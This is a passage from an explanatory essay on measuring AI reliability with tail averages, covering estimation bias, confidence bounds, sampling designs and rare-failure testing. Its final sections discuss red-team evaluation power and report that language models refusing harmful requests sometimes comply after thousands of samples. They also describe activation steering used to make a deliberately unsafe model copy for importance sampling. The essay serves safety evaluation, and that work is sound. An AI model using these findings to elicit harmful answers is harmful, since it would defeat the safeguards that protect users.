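Suppose the airline requires c = 0.7. When α is above 0.1, the tail contains all of the disruptions and some routine requests, so the tail average is 0.95 − 0.045/α. This equals 0.7 at α = 0.18, so every group that makes up at least 18% of requests has an average score of 0.7 or more. The mean also stays at 0.7 or above if no kind of request becomes more than 1/α ≈ 5.6 times as common. Disruptions could therefore rise from 10% to about 56% of requests before the mean fell below 0.7.

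Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula leads directly to α*. The tail average is at least c if some cutoff q satisfies q − E[(q − S)⁺]/α ≥ c. Rearranging this for α gives

α* = min over q > c of { E[(q − S)⁺] / (q − c) },

as long as c is below the mean. For the airline, q = 0.95 gives (0.1 × 0.45) / 0.25 = 0.18. Any other cutoff gives a larger number, so a bad guess makes the system look less robust than it is.

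Risk analysts call almost the same quantity the buffered probability of exceedance. It is the probability of a tail whose average loss equals a given threshold. Rockafellar and Johannes Royset developed an early version to measure the risk that a structure fails. The ordinary probability of exceedance counts only the outcomes beyond the threshold. For the airline, these are the 10% of requests that score below 0.7. The buffered probability also includes enough good outcomes to raise the tail's average to 0.7, which brings it to 18%. If disruptions scored 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ordinary probability would still be 10%, but the buffered one would rise to 26%.

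Li and colleagues apply their certificate to the expected losses of groups, whereas the buffered probability normally applies to single outcomes. That is usually the only difference, but the two can also differ when c equals the lowest score. F's tail average is 0.6 at every α up to 0.2, so its certificate is 0 when c = 0.6. One definition of the buffered probability also gives 0, but another gives 0.2, the share of tasks that score exactly 0.6.

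The certificate moves the difficult choice from α to c, and systems can change places as c varies:

| Required average score (c) | α* for E | α* for F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

A smaller α* is better, so F wins at 0.5 and 0.85 and E wins at 0.7 and 0.8. Choosing c is still easier for many operators, because a contract or an existing service often provides one. If the airline's human staff average 0.7, for example, it can ask how large a group must be before the agent is sure to match them. Very small certificates are worth treating with caution, because Li and colleagues prove that their estimate is close to the true α* when the true value is at least some chosen floor, and this guarantee weakens as the floor approaches 0.

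### The curve over α

E's developer could report the tail average at α = 0.2, a common convention, and show a clear lead of 0.725 to 0.60. F's developer could report it at α = 0.05 and show a lead of 0.60 to 0.20. Both reports would be accurate. An evaluator can prevent this selective reporting by writing α and the reason for choosing it into the declaration before seeing any results. An evaluator who uses a certificate needs to do the same for c.

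It is better still to publish a curve showing the tail average for every α from 1 down to the smallest value the test can support. Readers can then use the α that suits their needs. If one system's curve is never below the other's, the choice of α can't reverse their ranking. If the curves cross, readers can see where. Developers can't hide a weakness by choosing a favorable α, but buyers still have to decide which part of the curve matters to them.

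Li and colleagues plotted such curves for four models that predict Warfarin doses. Simple linear regression did about as well as the more complex models at every α they tried, down to 0.05, so the choice of α didn't affect the comparison. All the models looked much worse at small α, though, with losses in the worst 5% as much as six times the average.

The choice of α mattered more when Li and colleagues compared four models that identify land use from satellite images. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest loss in the tail, and its lead grew as α shrank. On images from later years, CLIP WiSE-FT was right 56% of the time and the others 51–53%. Li and colleagues had adjusted the confidence of CLIP WiSE-FT's predictions so that its average loss matched the worst of the other three. If this made the predictions less confident, it would also have reduced the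 largest losses, so the adjustment may explain part of the model's lead in the tail, but not its higher accuracy, which doesn't depend on confidence.

### Weighting several levels

Some decisions need a single number, such as when a program chooses automatically between thousands of candidates. The evaluator can then combine several tail averages. *OR-License* weights the mean loss by 0.4 and the average of the worst 20% by 0.6. Applied to scores, these weights give E a combined score of 0.78 (0.4 × 0.865 + 0.6 × 0.725) and F 0.73. With the worst 5% in place of the worst 20%, E drops to 0.47 and F stays at 0.73.

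Mixtures like these belong to a family called spectral risk measures. For scores, a spectral measure is

∫ w(u) s(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where s(u) is the score a share u of the way from worst to best. The weights w(u) must be at least 0, average 1 and never increase as the scores get better. The mean gives every outcome a weight of 1, while the tail average gives 1/α to the worst share α and 0 to the rest. Every spectral measure is a mixture of tail averages at different levels, as *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) sets out. If one system's curve is never below another's, every spectral measure therefore ranks it at least as high.

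Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, object that expected shortfall treats all losses in the tail alike, so it makes no allowance for a user who dislikes the worst ones most. That is why systems B and C from the ten-task example tied at α = 0.2. Dowd and colleagues examine smoother weights, including exponential ones, which for scores are

w(u) = k e^(−ku) / (1 − e^(−k)).

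A larger k puts more weight on the worst outcomes. With k = 5, B scores 0.68 and C scores 0.60, so they are no longer tied. E and F score almost the same with k = 5, at 0.744 and 0.745, but they score 0.40 and 0.60 with k = 25.

The evaluator has to choose k, or a whole set of weights, and Dowd and colleagues found very little guidance on how. They also show that reasonable-looking weights can give counterintuitive results. One family of weights is derived from the power utility function, which economists commonly use to describe attitudes to risk. Over part of its range, a user who becomes more averse to risk puts less weight on the largest losses. In their examples, the measured risk first rose with the user's aversion and then fell.

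*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses the weights to express how much risk an application can tolerate, and *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (2022) uses them to train systems for goals between the average and the worst case. Both uses suit a developer who needs a single target to optimise. In a published evaluation, a mixture of two or three named levels is easier to understand than a smooth set of weights, and the evaluator should also report each level separately.

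### Results at levels other than the one selected

A system that does well at one α may also do well at nearby values, which would make the exact choice less important. Cui and Niu selected programs on their worst 10% of runs, then measured their losses on the worst 20% and the worst 5%. In all three problem areas, these losses were lower than those of programs selected on the mean, by 4–5% for the worst 20% and 6–7% for the worst 5%.

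They also tried selecting on the worst 5% and the worst 20%, while still measuring loss on the worst 10%. Selecting on the worst 5% gave a tail loss of 9.56, which is indistinguishable from the 9.50 for selecting on the worst 10%, given the variation between runs. Selecting on the worst 20% gave 9.87, only slightly better than selecting on the mean. They expect the best level to vary between applications.

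Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025), in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, trained a model to predict how simulated physical systems respond to an input. They trained three versions on the worst 60%, 40% or 20% of the tasks in each batch, then tested all three on the worst 40%. The 20% version had the smallest tail error on all three kinds of input, even though the 40% version's training fraction matched the test's. On the hardest kind, the tail error was 0.492 for the 20% version and 0.547 for the 40% version. But the 20% version's average error was 2% to 13% higher than the 40% version's across the three kinds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 20% version's training tasks came from batches twice as large.

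Liu and colleagues report the clearest example of a reversal. They trained small language models to avoid bad responses at one α and scored them at others. When the task was to write positive film reviews, a model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.66 on its worst 20% of responses, while a model trained at α = 0.9 scored 0.29. On the worst 80%, the model trained at α = 0.9 scored higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.79. However, these scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across five training runs, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, where the differences were much larger relative to the variation in results, the model trained at α = 0.1 did better at every level they report.

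These results suggest that developers needn't worry much about choosing between 5% and 10% when they select or train a system. The choice may matter more when comparing two finished systems, because their weaknesses may be quite different, as those of E and F are.

### Whose failures count

The choice of α is partly technical. The size of the test limits how small α can be, and records of past use can improve a forecast of how far the task mix will change. But data can't settle how small a group deserves protection. Suppose 3% of users get an average score of 0.2 and everyone else gets 0.95. The tail average is 0.2 at α = 0.03, where those users make up the whole tail, and 0.84 at α = 0.2, where they make up only 15% of it.

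Li and colleagues defend their focus on the worst-off by applying the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle to a model's loss, which they treat as something to distribute fairly. The principle says that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. Because Rawls meant a social group rather than the single unluckiest person, the principle fits a tail average better than it fits the worst case.

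The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that always guarding against the worst outcome leads to absurd choices. Someone who followed this rule would turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash. Harsanyi thought that people who didn't know what position they would hold in society should assume an equal chance of each, and so prefer the society with the highest average utility. For an evaluator, that means setting α = 1, which averages scores over the whole deployment distribution.

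A tail average is less extreme than the rule Harsanyi attacked, but it still gives no weight to anyone above the cutoff. Suppose an update raises the worst 5% of scores from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowers all the others from 0.95 to 0.60. The tail average at α = 0.05 improves by 0.01, while the mean falls from 0.93 to 0.60. Almost nobody would want this update, which is a strong reason never to use a tail average without the mean. If the combined score gives a weight of 0.4 to the mean and 0.6 to the tail average, the update lowers it from 0.67 to 0.54.

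Rawls's principle also concerns people's prospects over a whole life, such as their income and opportunities. The worst 5% of an airline AI agent's answers might go to wealthy business travellers, and to different ones each week. An evaluator who wants to protect disadvantaged people should score the answers those people receive, because a low-scoring answer doesn't show that the person who received it is badly off in other ways.

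Who should choose α depends on who would be harmed by a bad answer. Liu and colleagues trained a single model that accepts α as a setting, and it did almost as well at each level as models trained for that level alone. Users could then decide how cautious the model should be. This works well when the user is the one harmed by a bad answer, but toxic or dangerous answers often harm somebody else. Similarly, an airline that sets α = 0.2 for its own agent is deciding for its passengers how small a group has to be before its bad results stop mattering much. The airline should at least publish the value and the reason for it, so that passengers can object.

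## Estimating the tail average from a limited test

An evaluator who has chosen the distribution, the unit of outcome and α still sees only a sample of outcomes. All of them contribute to the sample mean, but only the worst one in twenty contributes to a tail average at α = 0.05. The estimated tail average is therefore noisier than the sample mean, and on average it is too high.

### From sorted scores to an estimate

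With n equally weighted outcomes, the calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the scores from worst to best.
2. Multiply α by n to find how many outcomes the tail holds.
3. Add up that many of the lowest scores. If the number isn't whole, count only the leftover fraction of the last score.
4. Divide the total by αn.

With 30 outcomes and α = 0.05, the tail holds 1.5 outcomes. If the two lowest scores are 0.1 and 0.4, the estimate is (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.2.

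The worst outcome has two thirds of the weight in this estimate. If the grader had given it 0.4 instead of 0.1, the estimate would have doubled to 0.4, while the mean of all 30 scores would have risen by only 0.01. Troop and Godin (2021) warn in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* that plain averaging works poorly when so few outcomes lie in the tail, and they fit a curve to the extreme outcomes instead.

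It is easy to average the wrong end of the list by mistake. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) printed a definition that averaged the smallest losses instead of the largest. Thomas corrected it in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (2020).

### Why the estimate is too high on average

Suppose a system scores 0 on 5% of its tasks and 1 on the rest, so its true tail average at α = 0.05 is 0. A test of 30 tasks has a 21% chance of containing no failures, which gives an estimate of 1. It has a 34% chance of containing exactly one failure, which gives an estimate of 0.33. With two or more failures, the estimate is 0. The estimate averages 0.33 over all possible tests, compared with the true value of 0.

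A limited test tends to overestimate the tail average because the tail has a fixed size. If the sample contains too few failures, better outcomes make up the rest of the tail and raise the estimate, but any extra failures fall outside the tail and don't lower the estimate.

The table shows the average estimate for this system and for one whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Outcomes tested | Outcomes in the tail | 5% zeros (true value 0) | Even spread (true value 0.025) |
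|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.043 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.055 | 0.025 |

The first system is an unfavourable case. Its failure rate is exactly α, so if the test contains even one failure fewer than expected, the tail includes a perfect score. Quadrupling the size of the test halves this system's bias. The other system's bias shrinks much faster, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of outcomes.

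Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that the estimate is never too low on average. The estimate is the formula's highest value over all cutoffs when the sample's average shortfall replaces the expected shortfall. At the true cutoff, this sample version has the true tail average as its expected value. Because the estimate is the highest value, it is always at least as high as the value at the true cutoff.

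*Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) finds that the plain estimate also tends to understate the risk of financial losses. Expected shortfall needs a larger correction than value at risk at the same level. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce losses as extreme as financial ones, but the error is in the same direction.

Noise in per-task success rates has the opposite effect and makes the tail look worse than it is. An estimate based on a few tasks, each run a few times, has both biases, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

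### The standard error and when to trust it

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one test to another. For large samples of independent outcomes, the standard error of the tail average is

standard deviation of (q − X)⁺ / (α√n),

where X is the score on a single outcome and q is the cutoff. In practice, the evaluator uses the sample's own cutoff and standard deviation. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula for losses.

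The airline's agent scores 0.5 on the 10% of requests about disruptions and 0.95 on the rest. At α = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.95, so the shortfall is 0.45 on a tenth of requests and 0 on the others. Its standard deviation is 0.135, so a test of 200 requests gives a standard error of 0.135 / (0.2 × √200) = 0.048 for the tail average. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on each side, or 0.725 ± 0.09. The same test measures the mean score to within 0.02, about five times as precisely.

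The gap is sometimes smaller than 1/α. At most a share α of outcomes can score below the cutoff, which limits how much the shortfall can vary. With scores between 0 and 1, the standard error is therefore at most √((1 − α)/(αn)), a little under 1 divided by the square root of the number of outcomes in the tail. With 1,000 outcomes and α = 0.05, this limit is about 0.14.

The standard error supports an interval like this only if the estimates follow a bell curve. Chen and colleagues prove that they do in large samples if the scores are bounded and their distribution is continuous (no ties) and strictly increasing (no gaps). *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (2016) shows that the distribution needs these properties only at the cutoff, and doesn't need the smooth density there that estimating the quantile itself requires.

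Test scores usually have many ties, but ties are harmless if the edge of the tail falls strictly inside a group of equal scores. Bourigault and colleagues call this a positive quantile margin. The system with 5% zeros has no such margin at α = 0.05, because the tail ends exactly where the zeros do. In large tests, about half of its estimates are exactly 0 and the rest are too high, so their distribution is far from a bell curve. At α = 0.06, the edge of the tail would fall among the perfect scores and the formula would work.

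### Bounds that hold for any distribution

Evaluators who need a guarantee that doesn't assume a bell curve can use a distribution-free bound, which works for any distribution as long as the outcomes are independent draws from it. The evaluator chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong, so δ = 0.05 means 95% confidence.

The simplest version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample understates the share of outcomes at or below every possible score by no more than

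ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The test could therefore have missed cases that score zero and make up as much as a share ε of the distribution. These would lower the tail average by at most ε/α, so the true average is at least the estimate minus ε/α.

| α | Margin with 1,000 outcomes | Outcomes needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.04 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 60,000 |
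| 0.05 | 0.77 | 240,000 |

A margin of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 is too wide to be useful. With fewer than about 600 outcomes and α = 0.05, the guaranteed lower bound on the tail average is 0 even if every score is perfect.

Suppose a system fails 20 of 1,000 pass/fail tasks, so its estimated tail average at α = 0.05 is 0.6. The DKW bound guarantees only that the tail average is at least 0. The standard error gives an approximate one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.45. Because the scores are pass/fail, the evaluator can also calculate an exact upper limit of 2.9% for the failure rate. This guarantees a tail average of at least 0.42, which is almost as tight as the approximate limit.

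Theory also suggests that the DKW bound is looser than necessary for small α. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves that an error proportional to 1/α is unavoidable when losses can be extremely large. For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound that grows with 1/√α and is tighter when the average loss in the tail is small.

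The DKW inequality covers the whole distribution at once, so an evaluator can publish a tail average for every α, each with a lower limit, and all the limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use this to report several measures from one set of simulations. In a simulated coupon-collecting problem, they estimated the average number of draws in the lowest 30% of runs. With 100 runs, the estimate was 8.90, with an interval from 4.56 to 10.14. With 1,000 runs, it was 8.71, with an interval from 7.28 to 9.21. Both intervals extend much further down than up because the lower limit has to allow for very low results that never appeared in the runs.

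### Tighter guarantees

The DKW inequality allows for the same error everywhere in the distribution, although sampling error is smaller near the ends. In a test of 1,000 outcomes, the DKW allowance is 0.039 at every point, but the share of outcomes that falls in the true worst 5% has a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.016 for the share below the true median.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, set a separate limit for each ranked outcome. If 500 outcomes come from a continuous distribution, the share of the population with a lower loss than the tenth-highest outcome follows a known probability law, whatever the distribution's shape, and the same is true of every other rank. They use the Berk–Jones statistic to limit this share at each rank so that all the limits hold together with the chosen confidence. They then calculate the average tail loss of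 the worst distribution that fits those limits. Their "truncated" version ignores the ranks that don't affect the tail, which allows tighter limits on the rest.

They tested these methods on a model that identifies objects in photographs, using 500 images to estimate the average loss on the worst 10% with 95% confidence. Loss is 1 minus a score that balances finding objects with avoiding false alarms.

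| Method | Guaranteed tail loss | Actual tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (the same allowance everywhere) | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The best guarantee is still twice the actual loss. This is partly because Snell and colleagues wanted one guarantee to cover all 500 model settings they were choosing among, so each setting was allowed only one five-hundredth of the 5% chance of error. At that level, the DKW allowance for 500 images is 0.096, so hypothetical total failures would make up nearly all of a 10% tail. The guarantees were also cautious in practice, and the truncated method's guarantee for the tail never failed in 1,000 repetitions.

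In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) apply the same methods to choosing a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model. They calculate a guarantee for each candidate prompt, discard the prompts whose guarantee doesn't meet the requirement and pick the most helpful of the rest. One experiment compared 20 chatbot prompts on 3,500 user queries. It required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies had a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit on new queries, while the one their method chose stayed within it. This requirement limits a quantile, but the method can also bound a tail average.

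Chen and colleagues add a multiple of the standard error to the estimated loss. This less cautious approach gives tighter limits but relies on the sample being large. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested it on the worst 20% of 200 outcomes, a tail of 40. The limits should have held at least 90% of the time, but held only about 84% on each of the three tasks.

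Shi and colleagues' own method gives a guarantee for a specific batch of future outcomes. If the tested and future outcomes come from the same distribution and have no ties, every way of interleaving them in sorted order is equally likely. With two tested outcomes and two future ones, for example, each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/6. The method draws many random orders and assigns each future outcome the highest loss that its position among the tested outcomes allows. It then calculates the tail loss of each resulting batch and reports a figure that 90% of them don't exceed. The paper extends the proof to samples with ties.

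In the experiments, a model's settings were adjusted until the guaranteed tail loss was no more than 0.4, and the actual loss was then measured on 500 new items. On photographs, the actual loss differed from 0.4 by 0.082 on average with the new method and by 0.325 with the older one, truncated Berk–Jones. Too much caution makes the model list more possible objects to avoid missing one. It listed 6.8 objects per photograph with the older method and 3.3 with the new one. The new limits held 96% of the time. This kind of guarantee would suit a travel agency that wants to know about its next 500 bookings, but an evaluator who wants to describe the whole distribution has to let the size of the imagined batch go to infinity.

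### Resampling, and repeated runs of one task

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the tail average without a formula. The evaluator draws n results at random from the n test results, putting each one back, so some appear several times and others not at all. They calculate the tail average of this new sample and repeat the process several thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of these averages is an approximate 95% interval for the tail average.

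The bootstrap can also help correct the bias. If the original estimate is 0.30 and the resampled estimates average 0.34, resampling has added about 0.04. The original estimate is probably too high by a similar amount, so the corrected estimate is 0.26. In *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails*, a bootstrap correction based on a heavy-tailed model did significantly better than the plain estimate.

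But resampling can't produce a failure that the test didn't contain. When the system with 5% zeros passes all 30 tasks, every resample is also perfect, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. A distribution-free lower bound on the tail average would correctly be 0 for the same test.

The evaluator must also resample whole tasks rather than single runs. Suppose they run 100 tasks ten times each and rank the 1,000 runs. The patchy agent from the earlier comparison always fails on 10% of tasks and always passes the rest, so nine of the ten runs of each task add no information. At α = 0.2, its tail average by run is 0.5. Resampling single runs would give an interval of about ±0.09, as if the test had contained 1,000 separate tasks. Resampling whole tasks gives the correct interval of about ±0.29.

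A clustered bootstrap solves this by drawing 100 tasks with replacement and keeping all ten runs of each task together. For the erratic agent, which fails one run in ten on every task, this gives about the same interval as resampling runs, because its runs are independent. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know which kind of agent they have. The same rule applies to tasks that share a source. If twenty questions refer to one document, or fifty messages come from one conversation, the evaluator should resample whole documents or conversations.

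Dependence between outcomes also weakens the theoretical guarantees. Mulumudi and colleagues study sequences of outcomes in which this dependence fades quickly with distance. Even then, a sample of n outcomes is only about as informative as n/log n independent ones, and they prove that no method can avoid this loss. Repeated runs of one task can be worse, because the dependence between them doesn't fade.

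### Testing more where failures are likely

An evaluator can reduce the error without running more tests by choosing the tasks better. Suppose 2% of requests are of a difficult kind, and the system fails half of these and 0.1% of the others. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, so its tail average at α = 0.05 is 0.78. A random test of 1,000 requests would include only about 20 difficult ones, although they cause most of the failures.

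In stratified sampling, the evaluator chooses how many tasks of each kind to draw, then corrects the weights before ranking the outcomes, as in the airline's test with extra disruptions.

| Difficult requests out of 1,000 | Standard error of the tail average |
|---|---|
| About 20 (random sampling) | 0.066 |
| 500 | 0.029 |
| 244 (the best split) | 0.026 |

The best split follows a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which allocates tests in proportion to each kind's share of the distribution multiplied by its standard deviation. For a tail average, this is the standard deviation of the shortfall below the cutoff, so a kind whose scores are always above the cutoff needs few tests, however much those scores vary. Random sampling would need about 6,500 requests to match the best split's precision. To use the rule, the evaluator must know how common each kind is and needs a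 small first test or past results to estimate the standard deviations.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual tasks. The evaluator draws more often than the declared distribution would from tasks that look likely to fail, and weights each result by the task's declared probability divided by its probability of being drawn. If a task that looked easy was drawn with one-fiftieth of its declared probability and fails, its weight is 50, and that one result can dominate the tail. A common precaution, called a defensive mixture, is to draw half of the tasks from the declared distribution. Each task's probability of being drawn is then at least half its declared probability, so no weight can exceed 2.

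The rank-based guarantees treat every outcome as an equal draw, so they don't allow unequal weights. Zollo and colleagues use rejection sampling instead. They estimate how much more or less common each query is in the target distribution than in the test, then keep it with a probability proportional to that ratio. The remaining queries count equally, but if the highest ratio is 5, only about a fifth remain. The method assumes that the same query would get the same range of scores in the test and the target distribution, and it adds a margin for errors in the estimated ratios.

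They tried this on 38,961 hostile queries without toxicity scores, using 40,000 scored queries from ordinary use. The unadjusted upper limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083, so it failed. The adjusted limit was 0.015, which held but was almost 19 times the actual value.

### Tail-Influence Sampling

An agent's run may have many steps, and most runs never reach the steps where the worst failures begin. Tail-Influence Sampling, which Bourigault and colleagues introduced in September 2026, therefore tests steps instead of complete runs. It requires an evaluator who can put the system in a chosen situation and sample only what happens next. For example, the evaluator can write a prompt that asks the model to review a particular draft answer, without waiting for a run to produce that draft.

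The method starts with a small pilot that samples every step equally often. The evaluator uses the results to build a rough model of complete runs and find the cutoff for the worst α share. They then calculate how much each step's possible results would change the expected shortfall below that cutoff. Most of the remaining tests are divided among the steps in proportion to how much this effect varies, and a small share is spread evenly. The final estimate uses only the new results, which the evaluator combines into a distribution of scores for complete runs.

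A step that comes up often may need few tests if its results are predictable or never lead to a bad score. Bourigault and colleagues built an example in which ten steps come up equally often and have the same mean and variance, but only one can affect the tail. Tail-Influence Sampling had about a fifth of the mean squared error of equal testing. When all ten steps mattered equally, its error was four to five times that of equal testing, because the pilot used up tests and suggested differences that didn't exist.

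The method was used to estimate the average of the worst 10% of runs on CliffWalking, a standard toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Its mean squared error was 41% lower than that of testing steps in proportion to how often they came up, and 76% lower than that of using complete runs for the same amount of testing. These figures are for squared errors, so the typical error was about 23% and 51% lower, respectively. Much of the gain came from steps that occur at several points in a run, since each test of such a step improves the estimate at all of those points.

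The pilot can also miss a rare failure, and the method then tests the wrong steps. This happened in early experiments with language models, so Bourigault and colleagues added an "anchored" version that averages the influence-based allocation with one based on how often each step comes up. Every step then gets at least half of what either allocation would give it.

They tested the anchored version on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company reports, with models that repeatedly reviewed candidate answers. With one model, Phi-4-mini, they report a mean squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with complete runs for reviews with six model calls, and about 1.6 to 3.4 times lower across all the test budgets they tried. With another model, Qwen3-4B, complete runs gave the more accurate estimate for reviews with three calls.

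The focus on the tail doesn't explain the FinQA gains, either. An anchored allocation designed for estimating the mean did as well or better in all 12 six-call comparisons. Failures there were mostly rarer than α, which makes the tail average a rescaled mean. On harder multiple-choice questions, with a scoring rule that heavily penalised confident mistakes, the version designed for the tail won 23 of 24 comparisons. Bourigault and colleagues suggest calculating both allocations from the pilot and using the tail-based one only if the two differ enough. This rule picked the better method, or tied, in 141 of 148 cases.

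All of these tests involved a limited set of situations that could recur. The review prompts contained the current answer and a confidence level but no history, so there were fewer than a hundred situations per question. But an agent that has worked for an hour has a long transcript that will probably never recur. Its evaluator would first have to group similar situations, and may find it easier to run complete tasks and include more of the kinds that tend to fail.

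## Failures too rare to appear in the test

A system that will cause a disaster can still have an almost perfect tail average. Suppose a system fails completely, scoring 0, on one task in a million and scores 1 on all the others. Its tail average at α = 0.05 is 1 − 0.000001/0.05 = 0.99998. On a scale from 0 to 1, a failure this rare can lower the tail average by at most 0.00002, as it does here. If the outcomes at the edge of the tail scored 0.6, the drop would be 0.000012, because the zeros would replace scores of 0.6 instead of 1.

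At a million requests a day, this system fails completely about once a day. An ordinary test cannot detect a drop of 0.00002, because the standard error of a tail average from 1,000 outcomes can be as large as 0.14. Severity weights don't help, because the failure already has the lowest possible score. A tail fraction of one in a million would bring the tail average down to 0, but the evaluator would need a million tasks to put even one outcome in that tail.

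An evaluator should report the probability of a failure separately when a single occurrence would matter, however well the system did everything else. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth, and excludes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. That definition is too narrow for deciding what to report, because a city licensing the car would want a separate figure for the risk to pedestrians. The expected number of occurrences is a better guide. A one-in-a-million failure will probably never happen to a firm that makes 1,000 requests a year, but a service with a million requests a day should expect 365 a year. An average score is enough if each of those failures is a garbled reply, but the probability needs to be reported separately if each one is a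 deleted database.

### What a clean test shows

If a failure has probability p, the chance that n independent trials contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

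| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The trials must be independent draws from the distribution the evaluator cares about, so ten runs of each of 30 tasks don't count as 300 trials. The grader must also recognise failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

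Developers and regulators often want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability altogether. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a statistical test. The evaluator sets a threshold rate and counts how often the model succeeds at the dangerous task. The evaluator can conclude that the true rate is below the threshold only if a count that low would be unlikely when the true rate equals the threshold. For a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, 299 attempts without a success are enough.

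A model can easily miss this standard even when its true failure rate is below the threshold. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of 299 attempts without a failure is only 22%, and at 0.1% it is 74%. A test with a low chance of reaching the right conclusion is underpowered. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited evaluations are underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply.

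They also describe a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each attempt and stops once the evidence clearly favours one conclusion. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. Testing many capabilities increases the number of attempts needed for each. A simple correction keeps the chance of any false conclusion across ten capabilities at 5% by limiting each test to 0.5%, which requires about 530 clean attempts per capability.

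A clean test is also weaker evidence when failure rates are very low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares a system with another that fails half as often. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence that the tested system is the safer one. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts is less than twice as likely from the safer system.

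Better attacks can provide more evidence than extra prompts. If an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one, a failed attempt is nine times as likely on the safe system. If it works 90% of the time on the unsafe system and 85% on the safe one, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely on the safe system. Both attacks succeed equally often against unsafe systems, so that rate alone doesn't determine how strongly a failed attempt indicates safety.

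If a failure occurs only on a known kind of request, an evaluator can also set a tighter limit on its rate by testing those requests directly. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about drug doses. If the system answers 3,000 of these without giving dangerous advice, its failure rate on them is at most 0.1%, so such failures affect at most one request in 10 million overall. Random sampling would need 30 million requests without such a failure to give the same limit. The calculation requires knowing how common these requests are, and it covers no other kind of failure.

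### Rare answers to the same question

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also presented at ICML, measured how often this happens. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, none worded to get round the models' safety training. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

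| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They make harmful answers common through activation steering. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations while the model generates an answer. They weight the harmful answers to correct for how much likelier the steered model was to generate them. Suppose half of the steered model's answers are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to generate each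 of them. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001.

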